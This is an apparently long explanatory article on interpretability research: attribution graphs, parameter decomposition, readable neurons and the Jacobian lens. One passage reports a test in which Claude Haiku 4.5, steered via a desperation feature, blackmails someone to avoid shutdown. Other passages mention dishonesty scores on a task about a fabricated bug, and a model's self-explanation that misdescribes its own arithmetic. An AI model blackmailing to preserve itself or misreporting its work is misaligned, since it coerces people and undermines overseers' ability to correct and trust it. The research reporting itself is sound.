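A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model, but not how the model computes them. Anthropic's researchers therefore use transcoders, which have the same structure but a different task. A transcoder receives the input of an MLP and learns to predict the MLP's output, so its features can stand in for the neurons. In the version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed, each feature reads from the residual stream in one layer and can write to that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer ℓ is then a sum over the feature activations a of all layers up to it:

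predicted MLP output at ℓ = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) · a(ℓ′), for all ℓ′ ≤ ℓ

Replacing all the MLPs with these features gives a replacement model. For a small 18-layer language model, the best replacement model predicted the same most likely next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, because very easy predictions would have inflated the score.

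Half is not enough to study a particular answer, so the researchers build a corrected version for each prompt. They add whatever the features missed as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, and copy the attention patterns from the original model. The corrected version's output matches the original's exactly, but only because the correction forces it to. The two models may still reach the answer in different ways.

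The result is an attribution graph, which shows how features influence one another and the output on one prompt. The strength of a connection is the activation of the first feature times the weight between the two. Because attention stays fixed, a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming connections. Even short prompts can produce millions of connections, so an algorithm removes the weakest parts, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about 80% of the explained behaviour. The remaining graph can still contain tens of thousands of connections, so researchers group similar features by hand.

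*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., March 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released five months earlier. The replacement model had 30 million features. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph contained features for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin, which suggested that the model had worked out the state first. The graph also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

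To test this, the researchers intervened in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

Another graph suggested that the model plans rhymes. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers inserted features for other words at the line break in 25 poems, the model ended the next line with the corresponding word 70% of the time. But they found planning features in only about half of the poems they examined.

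### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it does two calculations in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 57 activate features for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activate a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit. It detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table supplies the 5. Together, the two results give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

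The researchers also asked the model how it got the answer. It described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph shows no such carrying. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned the two skills. It learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, while its method of adding developed because it improved predictions, so the explanation need not match the method.

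The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in texts with no written sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit. This is better evidence for their explanation than the original graph, because they had derived the explanation from plain addition problems and it held in a very different setting.

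### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even in these cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is their own rough judgement, and a stricter standard might well lower it.

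Attention causes many of the gaps. The graphs show what information moved between tokens, but not why it moved. When the model was asked for the opposite of "small", a crucial step changed which tokens the attention heads attended to, and the graph missed it. In July 2025, Anthropic described a method for adding such steps.

The interventions are also weaker evidence for the graph than they seem. Researchers hold activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects on features before that layer must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

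Each graph also explains only one prompt. The obvious way to describe a whole model would be to list the connections between features that hold for every input. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider interference a central obstacle to this in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. Overlapping features produce many connections in the weights that serve no purpose, and Anthropic's team turned to single prompts mainly to avoid them.

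Researchers outside Anthropic can now use the method. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have re-implemented it, with support for small open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

### Two features for "green"

Attribution graphs are only as informative as the labels on their features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) describes a case in which the usual labels failed. The researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active features that both seemed to mean "green". Both responded to similar texts and raised the probability of similar words. Suppressing one changed the answer from "green" to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

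The researchers saw the difference when they looked at which later features each one influences. Feature A was connected to features for the number codes programmers use for colours, while feature B was connected to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". If this was right, feature A should matter for a question about codes. As predicted, when the researchers suppressed feature A and asked the model for the code for green, it gave the code for blue.

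They then tested the idea on ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer when suppressed. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had to rank the candidates from most to least likely. The score is

(rank of the correct feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

so 0 is perfect, and random ordering would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
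|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Activating texts, plus the later features it influences | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With the usual information, Claude Opus 4.7 did only slightly better than chance. Adding information about later features improved its rankings, but they remained poor. The sample was small, at ten groups, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. The researchers also made the groups hard on purpose by choosing features that looked alike.

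The difference between features for acting on an emotion and features for talking about it can matter for safety. In a test scenario, Claude Haiku 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, but it normally refused. The researchers tried strengthening several features that seemed to represent desperation. Only one made the model blackmail someone, and it was the only one connected to features for acting out of desperation rather than talking about it.

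### Splitting the weights instead

Transcoders and sparse autoencoders both rely on the assumption that one dictionary of features can add up to a layer's activations. Bushnaq doubts this and gives the example of a model that describes a thousand animals by fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. The direction for "elephant" is a particular mixture of these attributes. Some circuits use the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others use the direction for furriness, perhaps to predict allergies, or the direction for size, which also applies to houses.

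A dictionary can't contain both the animal features and the attribute features at full strength, because each set already adds up to the full activations. If it uses animals, a circuit that reads size appears to have a thousand small connections, and if it uses attributes, every fact about elephants appears to depend on fifty features.

One reader objected that the attributes are the true units in this example, because the model cannot represent an elephant apart from its attributes. Bushnaq replied that some circuits would still respond specifically to the elephant mixture, and that a graph of attributes would hide them. He proposed splitting up the computation first and then seeing which directions each piece reads and writes.

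Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights into parts. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that the weights are a natural place to look for a model's mechanisms because training encodes them there. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced an earlier version of the method. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended it to a complete but small language model with four layers and 67 million weights.

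They write each table of weights W as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how strongly one pattern, V, is present in the incoming activations and writes another pattern, U, in proportion. A remainder term makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. For every token, a second network predicts which pieces the model needs. Training reduces the number of pieces predicted to be needed, while requiring that the output stay the same when the others are weakened or removed in any combination.

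The last condition is stricter than a test that removes all the unneeded pieces at once. Two pieces might cancel each other out, so that removing both changes nothing but removing one changes the answer. Both would be part of how the model works. There are too many combinations to test them all, so the training procedure tries random ones and also searches for the most damaging.

The 24 tables in the model's attention and MLP layers yielded about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needed 205 on average for any one token. Bushnaq and colleagues measured what they had missed in the same way as Gao and colleagues:

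| Pieces in use | Loss | Training compute of an equally good model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| All pieces with any predicted importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with predicted importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

In the second row, a loss increase of 0.01 corresponds to losing almost a fifth of the training, which illustrates why Bushnaq objected to raw loss figures. The lowest values are similar to the 10% for GPT-4, but they come from splitting a whole model rather than one layer. The comparison is only rough because the models differ so much in size and training.

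The pieces that the second network marks as unneeded can still do damage in some combinations. After a 20-step search for such combinations, the model still produced partly sensible text, but after 160 steps its predictions no longer resembled the original model's. Bushnaq and colleagues think complete resistance to such searches would not be desirable, but the result means that the division into needed and unneeded pieces is only approximate.

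They also found that their method predicted text better than transcoders for a given number of active parts when each method used its standard training. This advantage disappeared when all methods were trained towards the same goals, though the transcoders did worse whenever the test differed from their training goal.

The method has a clearer advantage with attention, which it splits the same way as any other layer. It found pieces that work together across several attention heads, for instance to move information from one token to the next. This would be hard to detect by analyzing each head as a unit.

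Researchers can also edit the pieces. *Paper Summary*, from Goodfire, the company where several of the researchers work, describes a piece that responds to the eyes of emoticons such as ":)". The researchers changed its output so that the model predicted an "o" for the mouth, which turned all emoticons into shocked faces. The edit needed no further training and had few side effects, although ordinary retraining performed somewhat better. Goodfire plans to apply the method to larger models but expects it to need further changes first.

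## The dispute over whether single neurons can be read

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and parameter decomposition all replace a model's neurons with other units, because most researchers had concluded that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata's work helped establish this view, but in October 2026 he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was mistaken and that most neurons make sense as they are. If he is right, researchers can study models directly, without the errors that a reconstruction introduces.

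### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The best-known evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah also found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They interpreted this as superposition, meaning that the network had too few neurons to give each feature its own, so it stored the car feature in the dog neurons, and a later layer could recover it.

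Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In 2023, Anthropic's researchers rated neurons in a one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. That year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2, then tested the descriptions by predicting activations from them. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

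### The image model revisited

Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, disputes the earlier interpretation of InceptionV1. He thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. He also says that no later layer recovers the car signal from the dog neurons, although superposition would require one to do so. He knows of no second published circuit of this kind.

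Cammarata blames weak tools and the network's design for the unreadable last layer of InceptionV1. Since 2014, engineers have changed how they build networks so that deep layers learn better. He retrained InceptionV1 with such changes, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret.

He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. This tests superposition, which predicts that small networks, being short of neurons, will combine unrelated things in a single neuron. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars.

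The size experiment is good evidence against superposition in this image model, but much weaker evidence about language models, which have far more to store. The original design still produces messy deep layers when Cammarata retrains it. Readability therefore depends on how engineers build a network, and each kind of network has to be tested separately.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixed neurons by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts, during training, to detect patterns related to those it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training would find two triggers that seem unrelated.

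People can find a plausible link between almost any two triggers after the fact, so such a link proves little. Watching a neuron develop is better evidence because it shows the steps in between. But even a correct history doesn't make the finished neuron simpler, because predicting when it will be active still requires knowing about both "iy" and "do it yourself".

### What the 90% estimate counts

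Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about nine in ten neuron poles have a single main job, though many also have related minor jobs. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. He calls the audits behind these figures preliminary.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Neurons in the original transformer design have no negative activations, but those in most recent models do. Such a neuron takes two measurements of the residual stream, the gate and the up value, and multiplies them after passing the gate through a function called SiLU:

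activation = SiLU(gate) × up

When the gate is strongly negative, SiLU gives almost zero, and when the gate is strongly positive, SiLU gives roughly the gate itself. The gate therefore mostly controls whether the neuron is active, and the up value controls the sign. The neuron multiplies its output vector, a fixed list of numbers, by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream. A negative activation subtracts the vector, so positive and negative activations have opposite effects, and quite different texts can produce them.

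Counting poles gives a more favorable result than counting neurons. Suppose a neuron has positive activations on recipes and negative ones on tax law. It counts as two poles, each with one meaning, although a person looking at the whole neuron would call it polysemantic. Counting this way is defensible, since later layers can respond differently to positive and negative activations. But it is one reason not to compare the 90% directly with the 1.7% from 2023, and the models, tools and criterion also changed.

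The estimate also depends on the activation cutoff. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the era, so it has one job with a high cutoff and several related jobs with a low one. Researchers can set the cutoff as a percentile of all the neuron's activations or as a fraction of its strongest activation, and the two methods can give different answers.

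Errors in the tools can lower the figure. Cammarata's tool flagged apparently unrelated functions for the *Titanic* neuron, but in many cases the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it examined only the preceding text. When he studied small samples more closely and counted only strong activations, about 97% of the poles were not arbitrary mixtures. He advises against taking any single score too seriously, and says he kept one in the essay because early reviewers felt lost without it.

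### Removing 92% of the activations

Other researchers had already returned to neurons by then. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. They also traced circuits directly through neurons.

The most detailed evidence for Cammarata's position came in November, from a team at Goodfire that included him. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large one, and a component called the router picks a few of them for each token. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, each layer also has a shared expert that is always active.

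The team first asked how many neurons the model needs at any one time. The experts that the router picks have 4,096 neurons per layer. For every token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. They describe the effect on the model's abilities as modest. But small increases in loss can be significant. In the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, an increase of 4.8% was equivalent to losing almost three quarters of the training compute.

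Next, the team examined what the neurons do by tracing which earlier neurons had caused a given activation and which later neurons used it. They grouped similar cases into "modes", each representing one role the neuron plays. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. This method can find a common purpose in texts that look unrelated and separate uses that look alike. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

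Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. The team tested the descriptions in several ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** The researchers deleted a neuron's activations, then filled in values estimated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a repair could undo. The figure applies only to strong activations.
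- **Writing.** A model used the description to write texts that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text seldom relates to a neuron's topic and even a vague description can do well. The label "ships" would separate passages about the *Titanic* from random ones almost as reliably as the label "*Titanic*". Separating them from passages about other shipwrecks would be much harder. The other two tests are more demanding, because a vague label is little help in estimating how strongly a neuron activates or in writing a text that produces a record activation.

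All three results hold best for strong activations. According to Tigges and colleagues, a neuron has most of its influence in the top 3% and bottom 3% of its range, which is also where descriptions work best. Most of a neuron's activations therefore lack a precise description. Each of these matters little by itself, and the 2.9% rise in loss roughly indicates their combined effect.

### What a neuron adds to the output

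A neuron can look polysemantic when judged by the texts that activate it, yet have a consistent effect on the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. One neuron helps the model name both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, in each case by pushing the prediction towards "John". An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron does not mention the name.

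Shone and Dunlap used a lens to translate the neurons' output vectors into words. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. They measured what a neuron adds, whereas Cammarata measured what activates it. Hacking and the Bible both activate the "John" neuron, for example, but it adds only one concept. A researcher who wants to know when the neuron will be active still needs Cammarata's measure.

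Shone and Dunlap also tested two other common objections to reading single neurons. One is that the same pattern may mean different things in different layers, which would make neurons hard to compare. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

The other objection is that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Their experiments confirmed this, since they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. But those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. An explanation can therefore be long even when its parts are readable.

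### Larger models use more neurons per token

The sparsity result of Tigges and colleagues comes from one model. The research group inneratom-ai (2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models, with between 270 million and 35 billion weights, in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. They measured how many neurons each model had to keep to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed for each token still rose about twentyfold. The same happened, less dramatically, in the other three families of dense models, which have no experts:

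| Family | Weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The falling share fits Cammarata's view that neurons become more specialised when a network has more room. The rising number makes short explanations harder to achieve. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect label, a nearly complete account of a single predicted token would involve 286,000 neurons. An explanation of one narrow behaviour could be much shorter, as with the circuits Arora and colleagues traced.

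The group also recalculated the figure for Goodfire's model. Tigges and colleagues had left the shared expert untouched, so all its neurons stayed active. Including those neurons raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12% were enough to stay within the limit.

The router may also make neurons look more specialised than they are. If it sends mostly numbers to one expert, that expert's neurons will seem to respond only to numbers. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective as they had with the router. Much of the apparent specialisation in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens. The group has not yet checked this for Goodfire's model, where the router's choice depends much less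 on the token itself.

### Where superposition may still occur

Polysemantic neurons and superposition are separate matters, although Cammarata's essay links them. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that neurons can be polysemantic without any superposition. Suppose one neuron computes A + B and another computes A − B, where A and B are the strengths of two unrelated features. Both neurons are polysemantic, but superposition isn't needed because there are two dimensions for the two features. A later layer can recover A by adding the two activations and halving the result.

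Superposition may also occur in one part of a model and not in another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, at least in well-trained models that are near full capacity. She gives four reasons:

- Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.
- The residual stream has a much greater need for compression. All layers share it, and it has far fewer entries than the model has neurons.
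- A network could correct the errors from interference, but this would probably cost more than it gains.
- The parameter decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues found fewer active pieces in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If the neurons were in superposition, one would expect more.

The tiny networks of Elhage and colleagues could compute with features in superposition, so such computation is possible in principle. Another small network seemed to do the same, computing 100 functions with only 50 neurons, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces its success to an accident in the training setup, which had mixed the inputs into the target answers. The network's advantage grew with the amount of mixing and disappeared without it.

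If Linsefors is right, researchers may be able to read MLP neurons directly and still need other methods, such as sparse autoencoders, for the residual stream.

### Which texts the researchers test

A neuron's description can fit ordinary text and fail on unusual text. A forum user, testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that researchers took up this work largely to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, which is most likely in unfamiliar situations. The user would therefore like to know which texts Goodfire used, and suggests trying others:

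- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
- random words strung together
- rare tokens that make models behave strangely
- instructions that developers gave special weight in training
- attempts to get around a model's safety rules

The same post proposes that an explanation should help someone predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. This standard is harder to meet than the detection test, since a person who reads a passage about the *Titanic* already knows its topic. The objection shows that the descriptions' success on ordinary texts is weak evidence about the cases that matter most for safety, but not that they fail on unusual texts.

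### Readable neurons and an understood model

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised the essay, and a researcher at the company called it a "major moment in scientific history", Landymore (2026) reported in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*. Other researchers were more reserved, according to *Media Monitor*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the modular addition study, found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the most advanced models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression.

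Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% need not conflict, because they measure different things. Cammarata counts the poles for which a person can name a main job, while Hilton's figure is about how much of the whole computation researchers can explain. If a model's residual stream has 5,000 entries per token, a neuron has about 15,000 weights: 5,000 each for the gate, the up value and the output vector. From the label "*Titanic*", a researcher can predict roughly which texts will activate the neuron, but not exactly how strongly, or how its output combines with that of thousands of others to change the next word.

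Hilton's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, also has an unusually strict idea of understanding. Its *Competing with sampling* contrasts the partial, human understanding that most researchers want with "full, algorithmic understanding". The organisation aims for an explanation that an algorithm can use to estimate a model's average behaviour. Such an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. By this standard, labelling every neuron correctly would leave most of the work undone. The dispute over the networks that combine shuffles is a small example of this.

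One can therefore consistently believe that most neurons are readable and that researchers understand almost nothing of a large model. Both percentages are imprecise, because Cammarata's changes with the cutoffs and the field has no agreed unit for how much computation someone understands. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata says that some readers have taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

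Chris Potts of Stanford University made a different criticism, also reported there. He considers the essay hardly more than a hunch and thinks the underlying problems are as hard as before. He said this in October, before the two November neuron studies, which provide much of the evidence the essay lacked. However, inneratom-ai was still preparing a direct test of the 90% estimate at the end of November.

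Whether readable neurons help with practical problems is a separate question, and the first results are mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour. Because neurons are already part of the model, researchers can use them without training anything or collecting labelled examples.

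## Reading a model's unspoken reasoning from its activations

Even if every neuron had a correct label, a researcher would have to combine thousands of labels to find out what a model is working out at a particular moment. Some methods instead translate the activations at one point in a model into something a person can read. A probe gives a score for one concept, a lens gives a list of words, and a trained describer gives whole sentences. These methods can reveal steps that never appear in the output, but a describer's sentences can also include things that are not in the activations.

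### What a successful probe proves

A probe multiplies each activation h by a weight w, adds up the products and adds a constant b:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + … + b

To build a probe for French, a researcher collects a model's activations on texts in French and other languages, then adjusts the probe's weights until its score is positive for French and negative for the rest. Barez and colleagues describe a wave of probing studies between 2016 and 2019 that found many kinds of information in the activations of neural networks.

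Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the first is 1 for French text and 0 for all other text. A probe with weights 1 and 0 and a constant of −0.5 then identifies French perfectly. But if the later layers multiply the first activation by zero, the model's output would be the same without it. The probe's accuracy doesn't show this, because building and testing a probe never involves the later layers, so an intervention is needed to find out.

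### How the Jacobian lens works

The simplest lens, the logit lens, takes the weights that convert the last layer into word scores and applies them to a middle layer. This assumes that a pattern means the same thing in both layers, which is roughly true only near the end of the model. The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, trained to predict the model's output.

In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers published a lens meant to work better than both. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It measures how a small nudge to a middle layer affects the final layer. Suppose raising one number in the middle layer by 0.01 raises a number in the final layer by 0.02 in one text and by 0.04 in another. The rates are 2 and 4, and their average is 3. The lens consists of a table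 J with such an average for every pair of numbers:

J = average of (change in final layer / small change in middle layer)

The researchers averaged over a thousand texts of 128 tokens, and over the nudge's effects on the current token and all later ones. To read a list of activations h, they multiply it by this table, rescale the result and apply the model's own final table W:

word scores = W · rescale(J · h)

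The readout is the list of highest-scoring words. Averaging over many texts matters because a nudge towards "spider" might promote "8" in a question about legs and "web" in another text. The average mainly reflects the tendency to output "spider". Including later tokens also matters because a model may use a concept well before it outputs the word, if it ever does.

The three lenses gave different results on a question that required the model to think of Mars before answering "red". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens showed only fragments such as "vah" in the first 58% of the model's depth, and "Mars" and "red" in later layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards, because it had been trained to predict the answer early.

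Each token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens direction. The J-space consists of all activations one can build from a few of these directions, typically no more than 25. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations, and its readouts are useful mainly between layers 38 and 92.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, a concept from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, most processing in the brain is unconscious, and information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once, which lets people talk about it and reason with it. The researchers claim only that the J-space has a similar function, and take no position on whether language models have experiences.

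### Swapping one concept for another

In their main experiments, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers measured how much of an activation lay along the directions for two words, then swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. In one case, they told the model to think of a sport and name it. It answered "Soccer", but after they swapped the amounts for "Soccer" and "Rugby", it answered "Rugby".

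This result is not surprising, since the lens is designed to find directions that make the model output a word. Swapping a word that the model never outputs is more informative. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the readout contained "spider". Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

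Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number. If the "spider" direction simply contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth. Similarly, when Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the readout showed 21 first, then 42, and finally 49.

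One direction can also affect answers to several kinds of question. When the researchers swapped France for China, the same change altered the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. They tried four questions each about countries, months, animals and numbers. Of 192 swaps, 76 worked at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked, but none of the 48 number swaps did. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the readout before the swap.

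A concept's representation is much larger than its J-space part. The researchers also derived representations without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts about a concept, and split each into a J-space part and the rest. The J-space part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variation in the experiment on naming things, and for roughly 10 to 15% in the one on unspoken steps. Yet it had most of the effect:

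| What the researchers swapped | New concept among the top five answers | Unspoken step changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the representation | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the representation | 5% | 28% |

Even the 28% depended mostly on the J-space, because it fell to 6% when the researchers kept the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

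Other tasks did not depend on the J-space. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continued the passage in Spanish and still noticed a French sentence inserted into it. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in all these tasks, so a probe could have detected it every time without showing which tasks relied on it.

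### What survives without the J-space

The J-lens directions can combine to form any activation, so removing all of them would delete the entire activation. The researchers instead removed the ten most active directions at each token, except those for words the model was likely to output next, and tested the model on fourteen tasks.

Even the heaviest version of this ablation barely affected the model's performance at answering multiple-choice questions, finding the odd one out, locating an answer in a passage, and judging a text's sentiment or grammar. But accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero. On summaries, translation, trivia, analogies, sonnets and a simple cipher, the ablated Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse than an intact Claude Haiku 4.5. Performance on school mathematics fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues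 think the written steps replaced results that the model would otherwise have had to hold in the J-space.

They conclude that the J-space serves flexible reasoning while automatic processing bypasses it. The claim about automatic processing is partly true by definition, because they suggest calling a task automatic if it does not need the J-space. They also can't yet predict which tasks will need it.

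Another experiment changed the J-space through training. The researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks and trained it to answer questions about which principles applied. The training did not show it how to complete the tasks. The model was tested on reporting on a task where an AI agent had invented a software bug. After the training, its average dishonesty score on this test fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1, and words such as "ethical" became more common in the readout. Removing the directions for such words raised the score back to 0.22. On a second test, about deceptive role-play, removing them undid only part of the improvement.

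### Whether models can report their own internal states

Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds numbers did not match the method it used, so a model's description of itself is not reliable evidence. But researchers can test such reports by adding a known concept to the activations. Gurnee and colleagues told a model that a thought might have been implanted in it and asked what it detected. When they added the direction for "lightning" while the model processed the question, it reported lightning. It did not mention lightning earlier in its reply, so the direction did more than make the model output the word. The model named the added concept in most trials.

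This is stronger evidence that the model can name a concept than that it can tell whether one has been implanted. When the researchers began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, its most likely answer was "elephant", even though they had implanted nothing. "Elephant" was already in the J-lens readout at that point, so they suspected that the J-space supplies the answers. They also found attention heads that specialise in moving J-space content between tokens. Switching off the top 1% of these heads reduced correct reports from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads did not reduce them.

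Models can also influence the J-space on request. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" topped the readout. When it was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying, the readout showed "nine" and then "seven". But its control is weak. Merely mentioning a concept put it into the J-space almost as often as telling the model to focus on it, and telling the model not to think about the concept did little to keep it out.

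Models' reports of their own experience are harder to check because nobody knows the right answer. Removing J-space directions made the models describe their own "stream of consciousness" in flatter, more mechanical language, while other changes of equal size had little effect. But their descriptions of people's feelings became flatter too. The J-space therefore seems to support language about experience in general, so the result does not show whether the models' reports about themselves are accurate.

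### A workspace or just working memory

In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Neel Nanda (2026) argues that a structure like this is to be expected from how transformers work. A model that answers a two-step question without writing anything down must store the intermediate result in the residual stream, the only route between layers. Many circuits may need that result, so it is efficient for training to settle on one direction for each concept. Some of these circuits output the word for the concept, which would explain why the concept's direction resembles the one for that output word.

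On this view, the findings do not require a comparison with the brain. Nanda calls the structure a working memory and considers the evidence for it strong, especially the swaps of unspoken steps. He finds the training experiment less convincing because many other theories would also have predicted its result.

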